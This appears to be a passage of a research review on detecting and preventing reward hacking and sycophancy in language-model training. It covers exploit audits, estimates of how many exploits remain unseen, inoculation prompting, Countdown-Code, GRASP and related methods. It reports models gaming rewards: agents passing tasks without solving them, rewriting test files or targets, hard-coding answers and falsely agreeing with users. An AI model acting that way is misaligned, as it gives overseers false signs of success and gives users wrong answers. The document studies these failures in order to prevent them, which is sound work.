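Auditors can find rarer hacks by asking models to look for them. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which AI agents tried to pass without solving the task as intended. The audit flagged 395 tasks as suspicious after more than 40,000 attempts, and a second round confirmed that 331, or 18% of all tasks audited, were hackable. The most common category of exploit, "hollow implementation", appeared in 2,243 recorded attempts, while manipulating timers, counters or scoring appeared in only 236. This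 method shows which exploits the scoring accepts, but not how often a model would try them in ordinary training.

Training can still reveal problems that an audit missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning run, describes auditing the environments beforehand and then making 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment exposed the names of hidden tests, and another exposed the published solution through the project's version history. Some of the 305 fixes addressed broken tasks rather than reward hacks.

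Planting known hacks makes detection more reliable but can still miss unknown ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) records whenever an agent uses a planted hack, but it counts an agent that exploits some other weakness as honest. The paper therefore describes its hacking rates as lower bounds.

### Estimating how many exploits remain

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often they see the rare ones. *STADS* (2018) applied this approach to software testing, treating distinct program behaviours as species. The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If $n$ observations include $f_1$ species seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation is a new species is about

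$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose auditors collect 400 successful exploits from a model and sort them into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear once and four twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exploit is a new kind is about 12/400, or 3%. Chao1 estimates the number of unseen kinds as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. This gives 18 unseen kinds, for a total of 48. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good–Turing estimates to assess gaps in machine learning systems' coverage, calls Chao's estimate a lower bound.

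The estimate depends heavily on which exploits count as the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied these estimates to short pieces of text that it grouped by shared words. With a strict grouping rule, nearly every piece was new and the total seemed unlimited. With a looser rule, the same data gave totals such as 191 and 550. The same problem arises with exploits because an agent can reword one trick many times. To estimate how many repairs they need, developers should group exploits by the flaw they use.

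Good–Turing estimation also assumes a fixed source of observations, but reinforcement learning changes the model. Once one exploit dominates, nearly every successful attempt uses it. A discovery curve can then level off because the model has stopped exploring, even if the scoring would accept many other kinds of exploit. To avoid this, developers could sample from a fixed copy of the model, patch the exploits they find, and sample again from a newly trained copy. Liu and colleagues report that patches written by language models often close only shallow exploits, so developers may have to patch the same flaw more than once.

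Testers also tend to stop when the results look good, which can make an ordinary estimate too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the chance of an unseen failure that holds even when testers decide as they go whether to continue. A small chance can still matter at scale, because if one attempt in 1,000 would reveal a new exploit, a training step with 25,000 attempts would include about 25 such attempts.

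Another method uses two independent audits. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes having one team find security flaws without fixing them, then checking how many of those flaws a second team also finds. If the teams find 30 and 20 flaws, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20/12 = 50. Together they have found 38, so an estimated 12 remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Two AI agents based on the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws.

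Evidence from ordinary software is mixed on whether repeated auditing leaves fewer flaws to find. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

### A protocol for the approval assistant

Suppose developers have 20,000 answers, half of which users approved, and know of three signals that predict approval. Correctness matches approval 90% of the time, while agreement with the user and confident style each match it 95% of the time. The three signals' errors are independent.

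To label the signals, experts check whether answers are correct, and a language model labels agreement and confident style. Labelling errors usually make a signal look weaker than it is. If correctness truly matched approval 90% of the time, but experts misjudged a random 10% of answers, the measured match would be only 82%.

**Test signals alone and in groups.** The developers train predictors similar to the assistant with different signals available. With ideal predictors and accurate labels, they would get these results:

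| Signals | Information alone | Lost by dropping them from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.53 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Agreement | 0.71 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Confident style | 0.71 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Agreement and confident style | 0.88 bits | 0.41 bits |

Dropping both unwanted signals reduces predictive performance by nearly twice the sum of the reductions from dropping each alone, which shows that each partly makes up for the loss of the other. Correctness carries a lot of information alone, but it adds little to a model that already uses the other two signals. Ten signals would have 1,023 possible groups, so developers with more signals to test could check only single signals, pairs and the full set of unwanted signals.

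**The developers can also look for signals that nobody listed.** They select answers that experts judged correct and rewrite the conversations to randomise agreement and confident style, keeping the original approval labels. They then balance approved and disapproved answers and train a new model to predict approval. If it does better than chance on held-out answers, some other signal remains, perhaps praise or length. They can use automatically discovered features to guess what it is, then randomise it too and repeat the test. Chance is the right stopping point here, unlike in Peel, because correctness no longer varies.

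This test can detect signals that are too weak to find individually. With 1,000 held-out answers, sampling error could easily hide a single signal that is right 53% of the time. A majority vote of 19 such signals with independent errors would be right about 60% of the time, which the same test would probably detect. Under the additive rule, those 19 signals together would also be just strong enough to outweigh correctness.

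The original labels record how users reacted to the original answers, but in reinforcement learning, users or a reward model will judge new ones. Developers can therefore collect new approvals by showing users pairs of answers that differ only in one respect, such as tone, and measuring how much approval changes. They should also change several signals at once, because users might accept a confident correction that includes praise but reject one that doesn't.

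**Developers can audit the assistant before and during training.** Before training, they sample its answers to mistaken users and record how often it endorses the mistake, praises the user or avoids the question, and how often each behavior earns approval. During training, they sample from fixed copies of the assistant and group any new ways of winning approval by the signal each one exploits.

| Result | Is it a lower bound? |
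|---|---|
| Number of unwanted signals found | Yes, if developers have excluded false alarms and duplicates |
| Information that a signal carries | Roughly, since a stronger model or better labels could reveal more |
| Loss from dropping one signal | Yes, as a measure of what the signal could do if its substitutes disappeared |
| Accuracy of the model trained on what remains | Roughly, since another model might find more |
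| Number of ways to win approval found in training | Yes, if developers group variants correctly |
| Total strength from adding up the separate signals | No, because signals with shared errors count more than once |

Most of these estimates make the environment look safer than it is. Suppose the developers reduce the known unwanted signals to a combined strength of 2.0. Correctness has a strength of 2.20, so the additive rule predicts that correctness will govern the assistant's behaviour. One overlooked signal that is right 60% of the time would add 0.41, raising the unwanted total to 2.41 and reversing the prediction.

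## Can unwanted strategies be excluded without listing them?

A single overlooked signal can reverse the outcome, so developers have good reason to prefer methods that don't need a complete list of unwanted strategies. Minimax-regret training needs no list of proxy goals but depends on a reliable reward. Naming the intended feature in the prompt requires a good description of it, and concept ablation still needs people to choose the unwanted directions. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the list with other requirements.

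### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reason in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model that already misbehaves when told to has little to learn from examples of misbehaviour.

Suppose a model initially hard-codes 5% of its answers to coding problems, and training on hard-coded examples continues until the rate is 99%. That raises the log-odds from −2.94 to 4.60, an increase of 7.54. If an instruction to hard-code already brings the rate to 98%, training only has to add 0.70. Even if that whole increase carried over to prompts without the instruction, the model would hard-code only 10% of its answers to them. With a weaker instruction that brings the rate to 90%, it would hard-code 37%. Instructions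 that elicit the behaviour more strongly should therefore protect better against learning it, and in four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, the strength of elicitation correlated with the protection (0.57 to 0.90).

In one experiment, Qwen2-7B was trained on coding solutions that were all hard-coded to pass one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than the original model, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in training and lower ones in testing. An instruction to score such reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, did much worse.

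The sycophancy experiments used problems about greatest common divisors in which the user was always right, much like those of Azarbal and colleagues. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct usually made it confirm fewer wrong answers later. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The training data taught the model both to praise the user and to agree with them, and instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly did not reduce false agreement.

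Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and their results show this selectivity more directly. They trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they instructed the model to speak Spanish during training, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English afterwards. This is useful if developers want the capitals, but if both habits are unwanted, they have to mention both.

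A broader instruction might cover hacks that nobody has listed. The prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describe a few example hacks, and one version then asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Broad instructions may work better in reinforcement learning than in training on fixed examples. If a model hacks in its own attempts while the instruction is present, the instruction probably contributed, so reinforcement may mostly strengthen the link between the instruction and hacking. A fixed example can contain a hack that the model would never have produced in response to the instruction.

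*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced the broader misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but other researchers found that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

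A model that agrees less with users isn't necessarily more honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the greatest-common-divisor task and tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions. Placing them after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and by as much as 55.3. But in every condition, the models actually corrected the user in less than 0.6% of responses. They refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. The paper calls this behavioural substitution and recommends targeting the component behaviours separately, which would again require listing the unwanted strategies.

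### Countdown-Code

The models in *Countdown-Code* play an arithmetic game in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. They can edit the file that holds the problem and the file that tests the answer, so they can earn the reward without solving the puzzle, by changing the target or rewriting the test. A separate check, not used in training, records whether they solved it.

The models first learned from about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with an instruction explaining that the model could rewrite the test so that it always passed. During training, both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated this way nearly 100% of the time. Once the researchers removed the instruction, they almost never cheated.

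The instruction named the exact loophole but didn't mention changing the target, an exploit that a smaller model had found by itself in another run. The example solutions had already made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to rewrite the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether inoculation against one exploit would protect against the other.

Inoculation also had a cost. A model that cheats in nearly every attempt gets little practice at the puzzle, and the share it really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Two other remedies preserved this ability better:

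- Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of puzzles, the most of any remedy. This requires checking every example once.
- Reducing the reward for detected cheating kept it below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzle. Comparing the files before and after each attempt is enough to detect both ways of cheating.

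The file comparison doesn't need a list of exploits because developers only have to know which parts of the files should stay the same. That is easy for a puzzle with one blank to fill in, but it would be much harder for an open-ended conversation.

### Has the habit gone, or is it tied to the prompt?

*Countdown-Code* concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. Critics of inoculation consider this a weakness. Training may simply have taught the model to misbehave when a particular instruction is present, an effect called conditionalisation. With the hard-coding numbers from before, the two explanations make these predictions:

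| Instruction in training | Rate without it, if training builds a general habit | Rate without it, if training ties the habit to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Asks for hard-coding | 10% | 5% |
| Unrelated to hard-coding | 99% | 5% |

Both explanations predict little hard-coding once an inoculation prompt is gone, so that result can't distinguish them. Training with an unrelated instruction can.

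The evidence is mixed. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse than inoculation prompts. But *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can stop a model from showing what it learned when those prompts are absent. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour too. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompts usually restored it, but in most set-ups also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke conclude that this dependence on the training prompt, called conditionalisation, explains part of the effect of inoculation prompts, and that how much it explains varies by set-up.

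One of Wichers and colleagues' own results also doesn't fit the simple explanation. The original Qwen2-7B hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so none of their inoculation prompts made it hack, but the prompts still protected it.

Dubiński and colleagues show that prompts other than the exact training prompt can trigger conditionalised behaviour, which makes conditionalisation a more serious problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in the format of those answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly eliminated this when the model was tested without it. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the instruction, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought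 the persona back in many responses. In a similar experiment with insecure code, the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers.

Developers who use inoculation may therefore have to list triggers instead of unwanted signals, and that list could be harder to write. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that how closely a prompt reproduced the model's internal state from training predicted whether the behaviour would return better than the prompt's wording or meaning did. Using an invented word in the prompt doesn't avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the prompt that contained the word, or replacing the word with English synonyms, often still triggered misalignment.

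*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts eliciting the bad trait protected models better than placebo prompts did, and that some of this protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in testing. Neither result would be expected from pure conditionalisation, in which the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present.

Training on a model's own responses also seems to weaken the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the answers, restoring the prompt produced misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning triggered no misaligned responses. Including written reasoning in the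 training data helped with DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own responses, often with reasoning, which may be why inoculation has looked better there. However, these experiments imitated only parts of reinforcement learning.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts, and reports that this narrows the triggers and preserves more of the wanted behaviour.

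In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that they train to produce the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter to the model and freeze it while they train a second adapter on the real task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second, so users can't restore the first with a prompt.

In three set-ups where inoculation prompting created unexpected triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of this method. An automated search for harmful prompts didn't find any either, although they call this weak evidence. Averaged over nine set-ups, the method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting but kept less of the wanted ones, with wide uncertainty. When the original model couldn't follow instructions reliably, only the adapters partly suppressed sycophancy.

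Developers still have to know what they want to suppress. An adapter trained on the wrong trait was much less effective, and a random one had almost no effect. But the examples can come from an unrelated subject, so developers could reuse one collection of sycophantic conversations for many tasks.

### Telling the model how strict the evaluator is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, deliberately make the model's behavior depend on the prompt. Each training prompt carries a label describing the evaluator's flaws. In deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training, and developers hope that the model will extend the relationship it learned between labels and behavior to this new label.

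In the sycophancy experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. These were the basic rewards:

| User's answer | Model calls it correct | Model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $\max(1, s)$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

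When the user is wrong, agreeing earns more than correcting them if $s$ is above 1 and less if $s$ is below 1. If $s$ is spread evenly over its range, its average is 1, so a model that can't see $s$ earns the same average reward by always agreeing as by judging every answer correctly. In a tie like this, the model's initial tendencies determine which strategy it learns, and this model was sycophantic from the start. A model that can see $s$ earns the most by correcting users when the evaluator is strict and agreeing with them when it isn't.

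The researchers then tested the models with suggestibility set to zero.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs with very different results. In six runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%.

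This was a fairly easy test, because about half of the training labels already made honesty the better choice. If the evaluator had always rewarded agreement more than correction, the model would have had to infer honesty from labels that never favoured it. In a second experiment, which is closer to that case, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing labelled with one of four slants, two progressive and two conservative, then asked for "unbiased" writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often, so the labels offset only part of the decline.

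Developers have to know how their evaluators err before they can write the labels. A general label such as "careful expert" might cover many errors, but each of these experiments varied only one flaw. The labels also still affect the model's behavior after training. False agreement rose again when the researchers described a more permissive evaluator, so a prompt that implies a lenient reader could bring it back.

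### Finding the unwanted direction in the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that needs no description of the unwanted behaviour. It looks for a pattern in how fine-tuning changes the model:

1. Researchers fine-tune the model normally with an adapter, which adds a matrix of changes $\Delta W$ at each of many places in the network.
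2. They find the strongest component of each matrix using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple input–output patterns. The strongest pattern has an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$, both of length 1.
3. They discard the adapter and fine-tune again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$:
$$g' = g - (u^\top g\, v)\,uv^\top .$$

Unlike concept ablation, GRASP leaves the activations alone and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the pattern. If the original model used the pattern for something worthwhile, the fine-tuned model can still do so.

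Alavi's proof that data alone can't show which signal is intended still applies, so GRASP needs assumptions. It assumes that the unwanted influence pushes every example in the same direction, as when one malicious character seems to have written all the code. It also requires that the task involve many different skills, such as the various ways to make code insecure, and that the unwanted influence be strong. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect a strong influence when the original model treats its connection to the task as unlikely.

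If the unwanted influence has average size $A$ and the task has size $T$ spread evenly over $r$ directions, then with enough data the match between the pattern GRASP finds and the true one is at least

$$1 - \frac{2T}{A\sqrt{r}},$$

where 1 is a perfect match. If $r$ is 25 and the unwanted influence is four times the size of the task's, the match is at least 0.9. If it is only 0.4 times the size, the guarantee falls to zero. If the developers wanted to teach one consistent manner, and the data also contained many small faults, GRASP might remove the manner and keep the faults.

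The researchers tested the method on three datasets. The insecure-code model had 32 billion parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion.

| Training data | Unwanted effect on other topics | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
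| Financial advice from Reddit, 70% right-leaning | Right-leaning answers | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first two rows, the task score measures how well the model learned the bad behaviour in the training data. The financial model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. The financial model's advice was still less substantial than the original model's, which scored 1.69.

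A comparison on insecure code shows a model substituting one internal direction for another. The researchers used the same gradient method with a direction computed from labelled examples of misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. The researchers think the model found new directions for the same persona. With GRASP's own directions, the rate stayed at zero after two and three passes.

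The researchers chose three datasets where they expected one pattern to be clearly stronger than the rest, and in all three it was. Their theory also covers an influence that occupies several directions, but their experiments removed only one direction per matrix. If there were several separate unwanted influences, the strongest pattern might capture only one of them or a mixture. Removing more patterns would eventually remove parts of the task, so someone would have to decide where to stop.

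*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies another method that needs no labels. Linear probes tend to rely on the features that shift a model's activations most. Whitening counters this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which made probes more robust on standard tests. Because it treats all directions at once, the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of signals. But it only removes an advantage that some signals have, and doesn't identify which signal the probe should use.

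### Strengthening the intended signal

Adding intended signals, such as the bird's beak and webbed feet, can be an alternative to removing unwanted ones. It makes the intended signals stronger relative to all the unwanted signals combined, including those that nobody has noticed.

For the approval assistant, correctness has a strength of 2.20 and the two unwanted signals have a combined strength of 5.89. Suppose developers add a second intended signal, such as whether a retrieved document supports the answer. If this signal is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it adds 4.60. When both intended signals are right, their total of 6.79 outweighs both unwanted signals, even if developers remove neither. It would still be enough if developers had overlooked two more signals that are each right 60% of the time (0.81 together). But the benefit disappears if the document repeats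 the user's mistake.

Tests of this idea on language models are mostly indirect. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. First training the strong model on unlabelled material about the task, to make the relevant concept more salient, reliably helped it recover the true answers despite the weak model's mistakes. Removing the cheating examples in *Countdown-Code* had a similar effect, but did so by removing the early advantage that cheating had.

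*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a less encouraging result. Two of its three models had gone through pretraining meant to make them better aligned. After harmful fine-tuning, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time. Strong inoculation reduced the rate to 0.2–0.3% in all of them. Strengthening a good tendency beforehand therefore gave no visible protection in this case, though alignment pretraining targets general conduct rather than one particular signal. None of these experiments varied the strength of an intended signal against several planted unwanted ones.

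### How the methods compare

| Method | What developers must know beforehand | Does the cost grow with the number of unwanted signals? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Yes, unless a general instruction covers them all | 75–90% less misalignment from reward hacking in Anthropic's training |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait | Probably, since each trait needs examples | Nine set-ups, with no unexpected triggers found for the basic version |
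| Evaluation-conditioned training | How evaluators err, and how much in each case | Yes, unless one label can describe overall reliability | False agreement down from 47.9% to 21.6%, with three of nine runs failing |
| GRASP | That one consistent, unwanted pattern dominates | Unclear, since more patterns mean more directions to remove | Misaligned answers down from 4.0% to 0.0% after training on insecure code |
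| Whitening | Nothing about the unwanted signals | No | Standard tests with linear probes |
| Strengthening the intended signal | What the intended signal is | The strength needed grows with their combined strength | Better recovery of true answers from weak labels |

In these experiments, only inoculation prompting was tested against more than one unwanted behaviour at once, and this was an unintended result of the data. The greatest-common-divisor examples taught both praise and false agreement, and instructions aimed at praise did little to reduce false agreement. A direct test would plant several unwanted signals in the same training data, apply each method while leaving some of the signals unnamed, and measure behaviour under every combination of signals, as Alavi did with photographs of cats and dogs.
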